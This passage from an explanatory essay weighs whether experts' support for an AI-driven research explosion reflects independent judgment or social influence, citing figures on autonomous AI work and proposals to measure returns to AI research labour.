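If the first reading is right, experts should change their minds when the evidence changes, and to some extent they have. Anthropic's figures for work done by AI with little supervision rose steeply between March and August 2026, just before the paper appeared. Christiano said in November that he had raised his estimate of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, though he had little confidence in the data. He gave reasons that others can examine. Infobae reports that on a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person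 about ten hours, the share AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He also thought that AI had brought more progress in mathematics that October than the whole previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asks what would happen if machine learning, which he considers similar but messier, went the same way.

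If the second reading is right, people should change their minds after meeting someone who already believes in an explosion. This has also happened, but it is hard to separate from the first prediction because the people with the best evidence are often believers. Pachocki and Clark have seen data from inside OpenAI and Anthropic that university researchers haven't seen. A scientist who talks to them may be learning important facts, absorbing their companies' assumptions, or both.

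If many experts had examined the argument separately, they should disagree about its details. One might see computing power as the main obstacle, another the time it takes to train a model, and their estimates would differ. The September paper discusses these obstacles at length but doesn't give each author's probability, so readers can't see how much they differ. The interviews by Field and colleagues are better evidence, because the researchers spoke separately and raised a variety of technical doubts, which suggests that many had thought about the argument for themselves. But not all of them accepted it, and the academics were more doubtful than the others. Independent experts therefore agree about the explosion much less than the list of names on the September paper suggests.

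Each reading fits some people better than others. Bengio wrote out his own version of the argument in October 2024, before Anthropic published its figures and well before most of his colleagues said anything similar in public. He seems to have thought it through himself, even if others gave him the idea. Hinton fits the second reading better. His post of 3 October 2026 was about what other researchers had come to believe, and in November he adopted Christiano's sense of urgency but kept his own longer timeline. The only evidence of Barto's view is his signature.

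Better data could help tell the readings apart. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would allow outside economists to estimate *r* properly. If economists with no ties to any of the authors got 0.8, experts who had accepted the case for an explosion on its merits should say publicly that it had become less likely, while keeping any concerns that didn't depend on it. People who had joined a cause would be more likely to go on as before, or to find a new argument for the same conclusion. An estimate of 1.5 would be the independent support for an explosion that the signatures can't provide.

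Even this test might be hard to interpret. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not resolve the dispute, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI wrote all of a company's code, someone who believes that progress depends mostly on experiments could still expect a plateau, while someone who believes that it depends mostly on ideas would see a sign that an explosion was near. An expert who didn't change their mind after an estimate of 0.8 might therefore be stubborn or have a good reason to distrust the estimate. It would be much easier to tell which if each signatory wrote down now how likely they think an explosion is and what result would change their mind.
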